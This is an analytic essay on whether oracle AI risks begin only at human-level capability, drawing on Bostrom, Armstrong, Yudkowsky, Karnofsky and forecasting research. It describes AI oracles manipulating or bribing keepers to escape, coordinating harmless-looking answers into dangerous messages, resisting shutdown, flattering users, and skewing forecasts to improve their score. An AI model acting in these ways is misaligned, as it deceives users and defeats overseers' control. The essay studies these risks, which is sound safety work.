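# Does the danger of oracle AI begin only at superhuman capability?

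## What an oracle AI is and what the threshold claim says

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence that affects the world only by answering questions. This definition closely follows the one in *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). The answers have further effects only if the questioner believes them or acts on them. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

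Narrow oracles are old and unremarkable. According to Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 15* (2014), which summarises the part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on oracles, his example is the pocket calculator, which beats any human at arithmetic and threatens nobody. The debate concerns systems that could take open-ended questions, such as what a company's shares will cost in three months or which of several research projects deserves funding.

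### Why oracles looked safer

Bostrom compares the oracle with two more active designs. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, while a sovereign acts on its own, possibly towards long-range goals. The oracle seems the safest of the three because its output affects the world only through a person. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) adds that designers can build a question-answering system without long-term goals.

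The format also allows precautions that would make a more active system far less useful. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) mentions limiting the oracle to "yes" and "no", and resetting it after every question so that it cannot manipulate a questioner over many conversations. Even under such limits, an oracle might be useful, for instance by helping researchers with the technical problems of designing more independent systems safely. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) notes that some authors want developers to build AI as a type of oracle, and asks whether such an oracle could really be singular and isolated.

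Bostrom was wary of ranking the designs by safety. An oracle that works as intended still gives its power to whoever is asking, and that person may have bad aims.

### What people fear from an oracle

The other worries concern the oracle itself. The basic difficulty, according to Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, is that even a perfectly sealed-off oracle can still affect the world through its answers. Three dangers come up repeatedly.

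One danger is manipulation, which means changing someone's beliefs or actions by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, whether or not the system intends it. Manipulation is narrower than persuasion, which is changing what someone believes or does through any form of communication, including honest reasons. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine an oracle that wants more control over the world and gets it by pretending to be benevolent, or by bribing or blackmailing the people in charge of it until they let it out.

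The second danger, seeking resources, is less obvious because a machine that answers questions appears to have no goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, argued that hard questions have vastly more wrong answers than right ones, so a system that reliably finds the right one must be running a powerful search with a target. More computing power would help it hit that target. In the extreme case described in the LessWrong entry, an oracle converts all the matter outside its box into computing hardware, killing everyone, in order to answer a question more accurately. Bostrom, however, allowed that an oracle might be a mere tool with no agency, and the LessWrong entry also describes a class of question-answerers that have no goals and simply calculate outputs from inputs. This danger therefore depends heavily on whether a system that answers questions very well must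 also pursue goals.

The third is strategic shaping, in which the system picks answers for their later effects. Each answer may be true, or at least harmless, on its own. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, engineers have satisfied themselves that none of the 32 possible five-bit messages can do damage. They then ask two oracles for five bits each and join the halves, which gives 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible messages that nobody has shown to be safe. If the two systems can coordinate, each can send a harmless half of a dangerous message. One oracle answering a long series of questions presents the same problem if its reward depends on how the whole series turns out.

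An oracle's answers can also change the world even if the oracle has no strategy for doing so, as when traders act on a published share price forecast.

### How developers make an AI assistant, and how far it is an oracle

The AI assistant is the closest thing to an oracle in ordinary use. It is a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that developers have trained to answer questions and help people in conversation.

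Developers make a language model in two broad stages. They begin with a very large body of text and a network containing billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The network predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word), and an algorithm compares the prediction with the word that came next and adjusts the weights to make that word slightly more probable. After an enormous number of repetitions, the network can summarise, translate, write code and answer questions, which are abilities that *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists for such models. It is still awkward to talk to because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes another question.

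The second stage turns the model into an assistant. Developers usually show it examples of good replies and then use reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to the same question, and human raters say which they prefer. Since nobody can rate millions of answers by hand, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, developers fit the scores so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equals 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the two scores are equal, raters should choose A half the time, and if A scores one point higher, they should choose it about 73% of the time. The algorithm then adjusts the assistant's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. In mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the score instead, for instance by running the code.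 This process, called training selection, strengthens whatever scored well and doesn't require the model to foresee its score.

Armstrong and O'Rourke would wait until a forecast quantity F is known, then give the oracle a reward of −(F − o)², where o is its answer. This is a "proper scoring rule", under which the oracle does best on average by reporting its honest expectation. An assistant, by contrast, is often scored on a rater's opinion of its answer, and the rater may never learn whether the answer was right. The difference is one of degree, because Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow questions, such as which research project to fund, where success can be judged entirely subjectively. But training an assistant on approval rewards it for pleasing the rater as well as for being correct.

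Assistants also differ from the oracle of the thought experiments in who uses them. That oracle has a few human controllers, who know that it might be dangerous. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that the company has 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of people is probably somewhat lower, because someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* explains. Very few of these people will think of themselves as guarding a system that might be dangerous.

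In April 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on past conversations, which a background process combines into a lasting picture of the user. This memory makes the assistant more useful, but it is the opposite of resetting an oracle after each question.

Many assistants also have tools. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) describes the shift from models that only produce text to systems that browse the web, run code and carry out multi-step plans. An assistant that sends an email itself is no longer an oracle in the strict sense, because its output takes effect without the questioner acting on it. But much of what assistants produce still affects the world only through the people who read it, and the old worries about oracles apply directly to that part.

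### The threshold claim

The threshold claim holds that an oracle AI's characteristic dangers appear only above some level of capability. The argument applying this claim to today's assistants has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Each danger requires certain abilities. To manipulate, a system needs an influence model, which is a representation of how its own answer will change what the questioner believes or does. It also needs planning theory of mind: the ability to work out what someone knows and wants, and to plan what to say so as to change it. To seek resources, it needs to plan far ahead, and it needs strategic self-awareness, which means knowing that it is an AI with developers, training and hardware, and being able to use this in choosing what to do. Strategic shaping draws on both sets of abilities.
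2. Current AI assistants lack at least one of the abilities that each danger requires.
3. The missing abilities will arrive only when AI systems reach or pass human level.
4. Therefore the dangers start at that point, and not earlier.

The threshold claim is appealing because a con artist would have little success if he did not know what his victim believed, could not think beyond the current sentence, and did not know that he was a con artist.

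The premises are of different kinds. The first is about what manipulation and the other dangers *are*, so no test of a particular assistant can establish it alone. The second describes the current state of the technology, so it can be true one year and false the next. In the third, "human level" could mean either a fixed amount of ability (an absolute threshold) or more ability than the people involved have (a relative one).

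The three premises also support only part of the conclusion. If a danger requires an ability, and that ability arrives only at human level, then the danger cannot begin earlier. But the ability may not be enough to create the danger, which could begin later or never. Ruling out an earlier start is what matters to anyone hoping that present systems are safe.

### Necessary abilities, and the will to use them

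The first premise is that manipulation requires planning theory of mind. That ability may well be sufficient for manipulation, given a motive and someone who will listen, but the threshold claim depends on its being necessary, so that nothing can manipulate without it. The two are easy to confuse because the most vivid examples of manipulation come from skilled human manipulators, who have the ability in abundance. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that "very weak manipulative Oracles exist today" and point to news aggregators, which give readers stories that reinforce what they already think. A program can do that by counting clicks, so if "manipulative" is a fair word for it, manipulation doesn't require modelling a reader's mind. A defender of the threshold claim could answer that this stretches the word too far, and that the manipulation worth fearing is the deliberate kind. That reply is coherent,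 but it narrows the claim considerably.

Having an ability also differs from being disposed to use it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's simplest model separates the two. An oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. Nearly all the outputs just end the session, but one of them, e, eventually leads to the oracle's release, which carries the highest reward. A system that maximises reward will pick e if it is on the list, which is a matter of ability, and if it earns the highest reward, which is a matter of disposition. Engineers can change either condition. One of the paper's designs, the low-bandwidth oracle, permits only a short list of answers that its designers believe to be safe. Release would still earn the highest reward, but the oracle has no way to bring it about. Another design leaves e available but removes the reward for choosing it.

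Observers have no list or table of rewards for a real assistant, so they have to infer its abilities and tendencies from its behaviour, and they can err in either direction. If an assistant writes a superb piece of manipulation when a researcher asks for one, that shows it has the ability but not that it would do the same unasked. An assistant that never manipulates anyone in a test may lack either the skill or the tendency to use it. The threshold claim is about ability, so someone could reject it completely, hold that current assistants can already do everything on the list, and still think them safe because of how their developers have trained them.

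### When does a danger start?

The "start" of a danger can mean at least three things: the first attempt, the first regular success or the first catastrophic harm. An "attempt" here is any output of the dangerous kind, whether or not the system was trying to do anything.

Suppose a 55-year-old man tells an assistant that his chest tightens when he climbs the stairs, that he is fairly sure it is heartburn, and that he hates waiting rooms. The assistant compliments him on observing his symptoms so carefully, agrees that heartburn sounds likely, and suggests an antacid. Suppose also that it answered this way because raters had tended to prefer agreeable answers, and that nothing in the system represented what the man would do next.

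In that case, the first attempt at manipulation has already happened, because the answer exploited his wish to be right and so meets the definition above. It required no influence model, planning or self-awareness. The threshold claim is therefore false if the danger begins with the first attempt.

The threshold claim could still be true of catastrophe. To bring a whole country's health service under its control, an oracle would presumably have to give different officials different answers over many months, make those answers fit together, and keep anyone from noticing the pattern. That might well require every ability in the first premise, at a level above any human's. It is consistent to say that flattering medical answers began long ago and that a takeover by advice would require capability above a high threshold. But catastrophe may not require a plan. A slight bias towards reassurance,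 repeated in answers to a billion people, might do enormous harm without anyone or anything intending it, and the claim would then fail for the third onset as well.

Regular success is the hardest of the three to place, because it depends on the man as much as on the assistant. If he mentions the stairs at dinner to a sister who is a cardiologist, the same answer probably has no effect.

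## Where the early writings on oracle AI placed the start of the danger

The early writers on oracle AI mostly imagined its user as someone who has locked up a powerful machine, knows why, and reads its answers with suspicion. They wanted to know how capable the machine would have to be to get past such a person. Between 1993 and 2017 they gave several answers, which differ in the ability they name, how much of it they require, and whether the threshold is absolute or relative.

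Many of these answers describe an ability that would be sufficient for danger, whereas the threshold claim needs a necessary one.

### A mind faster or cleverer than its keepers

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) responded by asking the reader to imagine being shut in a house with a limited data connection to masters who think a million times more slowly. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to release.

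At that ratio, the prisoner does a year of thinking in about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge guessed that such a mind would burn out after a few weeks of outside time, but in three weeks it would have more than 57,000 years to think.

The prisoner in Vinge's example is no cleverer than the reader, only faster. Vinge called this "weak superhumanity", meaning a human-equivalent mind that runs faster. The threshold is therefore relative: it depends on the ratio between the two speeds, and slowing the machine down would shrink its advantage. To show that a better mind differs from a faster one, Vinge also asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would add up to any human insight. For an oracle, this question also suggests an absolute minimum quality of thought, below which extra time doesn't help, though Vinge didn't try to locate it. His prisoner example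 starts with a human-quality mind and a huge advantage in speed, so we can learn little from it about a somewhat duller mind or a smaller advantage.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished levels more explicitly in *The Singularity*, using "AI+" for systems above human level and "AI++" for systems far above it. He thought that a system that answered questions and had no goals of its own would, on the face of it, carry fewer risks than an autonomous one, at least in the hands of a responsible controller. But he expected people to build autonomous systems eventually, so he considered keeping an AI inside a simulated world. He argued that sealing that world perfectly would be pointless, because an AI that nobody can observe is useless, and observing it lets information out.

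Chalmers argued that an AI+ that knew about humans and could talk to them could presumably find many ways to convince them to let it out. For example, it could describe the diseases it would cure, or the people it would save who might otherwise die within days. He dropped the "presumably" for an AI++, which he said could work out from human psychology exactly which messages would succeed, and would leave if it wanted to.

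Both levels are relative to humans, but the lower one may require surprisingly little skill in psychology. A genuine offer to cure a disease gives the oracle's keeper a reason to accept, so a keeper who accepts has been persuaded rather than manipulated. The oracle's decisive ability in that case is medicine, and it might succeed even if it were a rather poor talker.

Chalmers also concluded that the keepers would have to stop information from leaking *in*, by not talking to the system and by denying it information about people. An AI++ with access to human texts, he reasoned, could easily model much of our psychology. Developers of AI assistants do the opposite from the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict enormous amounts of human writing. That doesn't make an assistant an AI++, but it removes a barrier that Chalmers thought a leakproof system would need.

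Another part of his paper gives a reason to doubt any threshold defined by general intelligence. Chalmers allowed that intelligence might not be a single thing, and he left open how far a gain in one capacity, such as programming, would bring gains in others. A system could be far better than people at programming and worse than most of them at persuasion. An oracle might then reach human level in different abilities years apart.

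### An assumption about weaker systems

In their 2012 paper on oracles, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed "human-equivalent intelligence or beyond" and remarked that "less capable systems are unlikely to pose much of a threat". This remark comes closer to the threshold claim than any other early statement because it is about systems below human level.

The remark is best read as an assumption that sets the scope of a paper about controlling very capable machines. It is reasonable for that purpose, but it is poor evidence that weaker oracles are safe. It is also unclear whether the threshold is absolute or relative. Human-equivalent intelligence might matter because the keepers are human, in which case cleverer keepers would raise the threshold. Or it might matter because plotting an escape takes about that much intelligence, regardless of who the keepers are. The "threat" in a paper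 about confinement is presumably escape and its consequences. On that reading, the remark is a plausible claim about when catastrophic danger begins, but it doesn't cover other harms, such as an oracle giving someone an agreeable but wrong answer about chest pain.

Some of the paper's other points are hard to reconcile with a single threshold at human level. For example, the three authors thought that an oracle limited to one domain would carry less risk. If so, the danger depends on the breadth of an oracle's abilities as well as their level. An oracle could surpass every human chemist at chemistry and still know too little about people to manipulate anyone.

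They also warned that an oracle trained on rewards from humans will discover social engineering, which means getting what one wants by manipulating people instead of machines. Given the paper's scope, they probably had a very capable oracle in mind. But the risk comes from the reward, and it isn't obvious that a system must reach human-equivalent intelligence before training starts to reinforce answers that manipulate the person giving the reward.

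In a temptation test, experimenters give the oracle an apparent opportunity to misbehave and see whether it does. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom thought these tests were informative only early in development, probably because a more capable oracle could recognise the bait and behave well during the test. This suggests another kind of threshold, which concerns what people can find out about the system. It is relative, because it depends on whether the oracle is better at spotting a fake opportunity than the testers are at creating one.

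### Tool AI: a question of design

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the level of capability was the wrong thing to look at. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) assessed the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. One of his main objections was that it neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

His example of a tool is Google Maps, which is far better than he is at planning routes. It scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. If he dislikes the route, he can change the settings and get another. The program doesn't select what to show him in order to maximise anything, so it has no incentive to deceive him.

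In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool shows the user what A is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. Programmers can replace the execution with a display wherever they can separate it from the calculation, which Karnofsky thought was possible in most or all modern software.

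Karnofsky believed that his tool design would still work for an AI with general intelligence, so a tool could pass human level and keep improving without ever becoming manipulative. He contrasted his tool with the "Oracle AI" of the existing literature, which he took to be an agent trapped in a box. But his tool is an oracle AI in the broader sense, because it only displays its conclusions and so affects the world only through its answers.

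Karnofsky answered several objections. Some people expected powerful AI to come from a program rewriting itself, and thought this would produce an agent. He replied that people could run such a process for a set number of rounds, or up to a set level of intelligence, and get a better tool. Others worried that a tool would start gathering data in dangerous ways. He answered that it would take its data as given, and could report that more data would help. He had also read Yudkowsky's earlier argument that a system needs goals in order to decide how to think. He found it vague, and thought ordinary software was a counterexample.

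Yudkowsky replied later in 2012, and much of his reply concerned the display. "Summarise this for the user" is easy to say in English but hard to program. To explain a complicated plan well, a system has to represent what the user believes, predict how each possible explanation would change those beliefs, and choose between the explanations. The display, which was supposed to be harmless, therefore contains what amounts to a model of how to influence the user.

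What the system tells the patient depends on how it scores its explanations. Suppose the score is the patient's eventual health, and the system predicts that an honest list of side effects would make the patient refuse the best treatment. The highest-scoring explanation then leaves out the list, even though no programmer told the system to deceive anyone.

A driver using Google Maps can compare the suggested route with the road, and the program can do its job without modeling the driver. Yudkowsky's examples involve answers that are harder to check. A chess program's full reason for a move may be a tree of billions of possible continuations. An oracle might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, when no human can verify that the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky didn't put it this way, but these examples suggest that a tool becomes much riskier once its users have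 to trust answers they can't check. That threshold would depend on the user, with a specialist reaching it later than a beginner.

In the LessWrong discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, one commenter carried the argument further by distinguishing two predictions a tool could make. It could predict what would happen if people carried out plan A, or what would happen if its own computation produced A as output. A program that makes either prediction could be called a tool, but only the second prediction accounts for the effect of the answer itself on the reader.

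One commenter on Karnofsky's original post argued that a sufficiently advanced tool that went wrong would look much like an agent that went wrong, because the mathematics inside would be wrong in the same way, but didn't deny that there might be some difference in safety. Another worried that people could hand a tool control of the world by following big, complicated plans they didn't understand, but thought that limiting the tool to giving directions would "raise the bar of intelligence needed to take over the world somewhat". It seems to me that the restriction does raise the bar, at least for catastrophe, though by an unknown amount.

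People can also lower it again. A system administrator in the same discussion described writing programs that answer a question and, once the answers proved reliable, letting the programs act with as little human input as possible.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom thought that a tool AI with sophisticated enough search methods might manage the search itself intelligently and begin to look like an agent. This threshold would be absolute, since it depends on how the search works and not on who reads the result. But the book is mainly about systems that greatly exceed human performance in virtually every domain, and Bostrom's list of strategically important abilities includes social manipulation, which a confined AI could use on its gatekeepers. The threshold here is relative to human ability. He also warned that a system might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it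 was strong, so good behaviour below the threshold would prove little.

### Arbital's separate thresholds

The most careful attempt to break "advanced" AI into separate abilities appeared on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles to which Yudkowsky contributed from around 2015 to 2017. Much of its AI material was about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* uses the example of a machine that resists someone pressing its off-switch, which would require two abilities. The first is big-picture strategic awareness, which here means understanding that the machine depends on a computer and that cutting the power would end its activity. The second is cross-domain consequentialism, which means choosing actions for their expected consequences even when the steps belong to different fields. A bee can build a hive and a beaver can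 build a dam, but neither can study the other's work and build a stronger dam with a honeycomb structure. Strategic self-awareness, as the threshold claim uses the term, combines both abilities, because the machine must know the facts about its situation and be able to use them.

According to Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, new problems should arise by default once a goal-directed system understands its situation. If it knows that it will take no further actions after a shutdown, it has a reason to prevent one. If it can also represent its programmers as agents with beliefs and goals, even in a simplified way, it has a reason to influence what they believe. An oracle with goals would then have a motive to manipulate its keepers. The system might learn the necessary facts because programmers taught them, because it was good at learning in general, or because it had improved itself.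 According to the entry, which predates today's AI assistants, the algorithms of its day were nowhere near using such facts, even if someone deliberately tried to explain them.

Consequentialism has a simple mathematical form, in which a system models P(Y|X), the probability of outcome Y given action X, and selects an X that makes Y likely. According to Arbital, this is enough, other things being equal, for a system to adopt strategies that help with almost any goal, such as avoiding shutdown, provided its search can reach them.

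For an oracle, X is an answer, and Y might be a high score from a rater. If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", the search has little to choose from. If X can be any essay the system is able to write, the options include manipulative essays. The danger therefore depends on the range of answers the designers allow as well as on the system's ability. Banning bad answers one at a time may not work, because a powerful search tends to settle on the nearest bad answer that nobody thought to ban. Arbital also points out that this kind of selection can happen within one part of a system. This is a problem for Karnofsky's argument, because a program with no overall goal might still contain a component that picks outputs for their effects.

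Strategic awareness and consequentialism are both absolute thresholds, because they would matter in the same way if humans were much cleverer or much duller than they are. So would enough programming skill for a system to improve itself, or enough engineering skill to build factories that copy themselves. Arbital's relative thresholds include:

- having options that people can't imagine, as an 11th-century reader might fail to recognise the blueprint of an air conditioner as a solution to anything;
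- gaining abilities faster than people can respond;
- being so far above human skill that the system can win from a weak position, as a superhuman Go player might beat the human champion despite a two-stone handicap. Talking its way out of confinement through a narrow channel is one of Arbital's examples.

Modelling other minds appears on both lists. The absolute form is the ability to represent other agents at all, which could be enough for a system to foresee that its programmers will get in its way and to try to hide things from them. The relative form is a model of human psychology realistic enough for the system to guess what its operators expect to see and show it to them.

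I find this the most useful idea in the early literature because it separates two of the onsets. An oracle needs a motive and a crude understanding of the other person to make a first deliberate attempt at manipulation, but to succeed regularly against wary people it needs a good understanding of them, and how good depends on who they are. Arbital adds that an AI might grasp the big picture roughly before it understands its programmers' psychology in detail. If so, its first attempts would probably be clumsy, and people would have a chance of catching them.

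Yudkowsky (2017) makes the most direct claim that an ability is *necessary* for a danger to arise. In *Sufficiently advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that we "probably don't need to worry" about an AI trying to stop people from pressing its off-switch until it knows that the switch exists and that pressing it would keep the AI from its other goals. This is convincing, since a system can hardly try to protect a switch it has no representation of. But the claim covers only that danger and doesn't extend to manipulation in the wide sense, which includes flattering answers that nobody planned.

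Arbital's thresholds also mark when developers might need to have solved a problem, namely by the time a system acquires the relevant ability. The entry explicitly denies that society can wait until then to start thinking about the problem.

A commenter on *Advanced agent properties* objected to the focus on extremely powerful systems and wanted methods of control that would work across a wide range of abilities. The commenter thought Yudkowsky alternated between treating overwhelmingly capable systems as the ones that matter and placing most of the key difficulties at intermediate levels, where an AI is better than people at some tasks and worse at others. An oracle with such uneven abilities might write more persuasively than its keepers but understand the consequences of its advice less well, so neither "below human level" nor "above human level" would describe it.

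### Superintelligence as a worst case

Armstrong and O'Rourke wrote in 2017 that an oracle could plausibly trick or convince its controllers if it was "sufficiently knowledgeable and skilled". They didn't say how much knowledge and skill that would take, and they admitted they didn't know how easy it is to manipulate people through answers or what precautions people would take. In informal role-plays of the kind Yudkowsky had organised, people playing the confined AI reportedly often persuaded others to release them, which suggested that human-level skill might be enough.

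Early writings on oracle AI dealt with uncertainty about where the danger begins by assuming an arbitrarily superintelligent oracle. This assumption works more like an engineer's safety margin than a claim about where that point is. A design that is safe against the most capable scheming oracle should also be safe against a less capable one, so the designer doesn't need to know the threshold. The reasoning doesn't cover an oracle that misleads people by mistake rather than by scheming, which a weak system may do more often than a strong one.

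Their remark about news aggregators supports the same conclusion. They treated manipulation as a matter of degree, and 2017 software as already manipulative to some extent.

| Text | What makes the system dangerous | Level | Absolute or relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Speed of thought | Human quality, a million times faster | Relative |
| Chalmers, 2010 | Attractive offers, knowledge of psychology | Above human level, near certain far above it | Relative |
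| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | General intelligence | Human-equivalent | Unclear |
| Karnofsky, 2012 | Being an agent | No level given | Neither |
| Yudkowsky's reply, 2012 | Modelling the user in order to explain | Perhaps where users can't check answers | Relative, by implication |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Social manipulation, sophisticated search | Mainly superintelligence | Both |
| Arbital, about 2015–2017 | Strategic awareness, consequentialism, modelling minds | Different for each ability | Both |
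| Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017 | Knowledge and skill | "Sufficiently" high, with weak cases already present | Not stated |

These writers disagreed about the threshold, and Karnofsky doubted that it should be defined by capability. Most of them described dangerous systems and said little about which systems would be safe. The main source to cite for the safety of weaker oracles in general is the 2012 remark, but its authors assumed this safety rather than arguing for it.

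## When an answer changes the facts it reports

The early writers mostly pictured an oracle with an aim of its own, such as escape. But an oracle rewarded only for accuracy can also gain by influencing the world, because some answers change the facts they report.

### Forecasts that make themselves true

Armstrong and O'Rourke give an example in which an oracle forecasts a company's profit, and investors and customers read the forecast. The company then makes 70% of what it would have made without a forecast, plus 60% of what the oracle predicted. Suppose it would have made 6 without a forecast. If the oracle predicts 6, the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is too low. Predicting 7.8 is also too low, because the profit then rises to 8.88. The only forecast that is still right after people read it is 10.5, the solution to o = 4.2 + 0.6o, where o is the forecast.

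In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the effect of announcing it. The forecast of 10.5 is a fixed point. It is also self-fulfilling, since it comes true only because the oracle announced it.

Economists worried that predictions could change what they predict long before anyone proposed an oracle AI. Oskar Morgenstern argued in a 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public predictions can defeat themselves, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) credits economists writing in 1954 with the reply that a correct public prediction exists under fairly general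 conditions. In Heitzig's view, the remaining problem is that there are usually several correct predictions.

In an invented example, depositors read an oracle's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If the oracle puts the chance of failure at 0.5 or more, so many of them withdraw their money that the real chance becomes 0.95. If it gives a lower figure, most of them leave their money in and the real chance is 0.2. Two forecasts would therefore be accurate, 0.95 and 0.2.

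Suppose the oracle's score is its squared error, (p − x)², where p is the forecast, x is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives, and a lower score is better. For an accurate forecast, the error averages p(1 − p), which is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 for the alarming forecast of 0.95 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 for the calm forecast of 0.2. An oracle that minimises its expected error will forecast 0.95, and the bank will almost certainly fail. This is a very small case of strategic shaping, with one question and one true answer.

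The score favours whichever outcome is easier to predict, not failure as such. If the calm forecast had cut the risk to 0.02, its expected error would have been 0.0196, and the same oracle would have saved the bank. The same preference for predictable outcomes appears with the logarithmic score, which developers use to train language models to predict text. In the original example, it gives expected penalties of about 0.20 for the alarming forecast and 0.50 for the calm one.

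### Why proper scoring rules don't guarantee honesty

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, but it can fail to reward honesty when a forecast changes the probability of the event it predicts. Let S(p, q) be the expected score of a forecaster who reports p when the true probability is q. The rule is proper if S(q, q) is at least as high as S(p, q) for every p, and strictly proper if S(q, q) is higher for every p other than q. Both definitions assume that q stays the same whatever p the forecaster reports.

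With squared error, we can see what goes wrong when q moves. The expected error is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term measures misreporting and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. If the forecast can't affect q, the forecaster can reduce only the first term, and does so by reporting honestly. If the forecast does affect q, the forecaster can also reduce the second term by making the event more predictable, and may misreport somewhat to do so.

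Oesterheld and colleagues also have a bank example, in which the risk of a run rises smoothly with the forecast. The forecast equals the resulting risk at three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Putting their formula into the squared-error score gives an expected error of 0.09 for an honest forecast of 0.9. A forecast of 1, meaning certain failure, raises the real risk to 0.946 and has an expected error of 0.054. No other forecast scores better, and the oracle gets this score by both exaggerating and increasing the risk.

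The main result is that when a forecast can affect the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is normally not an honest one. For any strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast isn't a fixed point (a forecast that is still accurate after it is announced), even if exactly one fixed point exists. Under fairly mild assumptions about how smoothly the world responds to the forecast, a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never both honest and optimal.

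This is because a small exaggeration adds very little error. If the oracle in the example raises its reported risk from 0.90 to 0.91, the real risk rises to about 0.906. The misreporting adds roughly 0.00001 to the expected error, while the more predictable outcome reduces it by about 0.005.

In 948 randomly generated settings with five possible outcomes, the straight-line distance between the probabilities in the best-scoring report and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were simple simulated worlds, so the figure is only a rough guide to how large the problem might be in practice.

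Better scoring rules help only partly. For questions with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules that make the misreporting arbitrarily small, if there is a known limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly where the reward is small. For questions with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreporting arbitrarily small. Even a rule that guaranteed perfect honesty wouldn't save the bank in the first illustration, because 0.95 was already an honest forecast.

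### What a system needs in order to exploit this

A forecast can cause harm by bringing about the outcome it predicts, even if the system that made it can't plan or model people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies. Similarly, a bank's credit model can rate a borrower as risky, which leads the bank to charge more interest, and the extra cost causes the default. This kind of harm requires only that someone act on the forecast, so it has no capability threshold.

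A system whose forecasts affect the world does not necessarily choose them for that effect. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) uses diagrams that mark the system's decision and its reward, with arrows showing what affects what. The system has an incentive to influence the world if one arrow runs from its answer to the state of the world and another runs from the world to its reward. In ordinary supervised learning, where a system learns from past examples with known answers, the first arrow is missing. The banks in the training records had already failed or survived, so the system's answers could not affect them, and it gets credit only for matching what happened. After deployment, it keeps answering as if its answers had no effect.

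These diagrams model the system as a rational agent. They show what a reward gives the system an incentive to do, but they don't show how capable a system must be to respond to that incentive.

In the invented bank example, the oracle doesn't have to be very capable. It needs some candidate forecasts, a prediction of what would follow from each, and a rule for picking the one with the best expected score. The predictions amount to an influence model, which can be extremely crude. Here it has two entries, one for forecasts of 0.5 or more and one for lower forecasts. The oracle doesn't have to model any particular depositor's beliefs or plan beyond a single answer. It needs hardly any strategic self-awareness, since it only has to represent that people will read this output.

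This counts against the first premise of the threshold claim, at least for simple cases of strategic shaping. These cases require a fixed level of ability rather than an advantage over people, and that level looks far below human. The amount of harm depends on the audience. If depositors ignore the oracle, both entries in its influence model should contain the same number, so it gains nothing by choosing between them.

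Developers might never intend to build a system that compares answers in this way. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes several ways it could arise anyway:

- A model could carry out a search over possible predictions, either because its designers built one in or because it learned to search during training, and pick the prediction with the highest expected score.
- A model trained entirely on historical data could generalise in an unwanted way once it was in use and knew that its predictions had effects.
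- Selection between whole models, including economic competition, could favour those whose predictions steer events.
- Developers could create powerful models by some method other than today's gradual adjustment of weights.

The first two routes fit the threshold claim best, because they require a model to represent its effect on the world before it can exploit that effect. The third route doesn't require this, and it belongs with the other ways training can produce manipulation that nobody planned.

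Hudson also tested what happens when training does reward influence, using a simulated decision-maker who asks what would happen under each possible action and then picks one. Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from earlier work. Action 1 gives a 50% chance of the outcome the person wants, and action 2 gives 25%. If the predictor is honest, the person picks action 1, and the predictor's expected logarithmic score is about −0.69. If it falsely gives action 1 a 20% chance, the person picks action 2 and the expected score improves to about −0.56. The person never discovers that the prediction for action 1 was false, because they don't take that action.

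The experiment had eight actions and eight outcomes. Hudson let the training algorithm account for how changing the network's predictions would change the decision. The network became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose and less accurate about the rest, and the decision-maker got worse results than with networks trained to avoid steering the decision. Networks that had already learned to steer did so less after Hudson removed the decision from the calculation, which is similar to training on historical data. Scoring two predictors against each other also reduced steering, since neither could then gain from making the outcome easier for both to predict.

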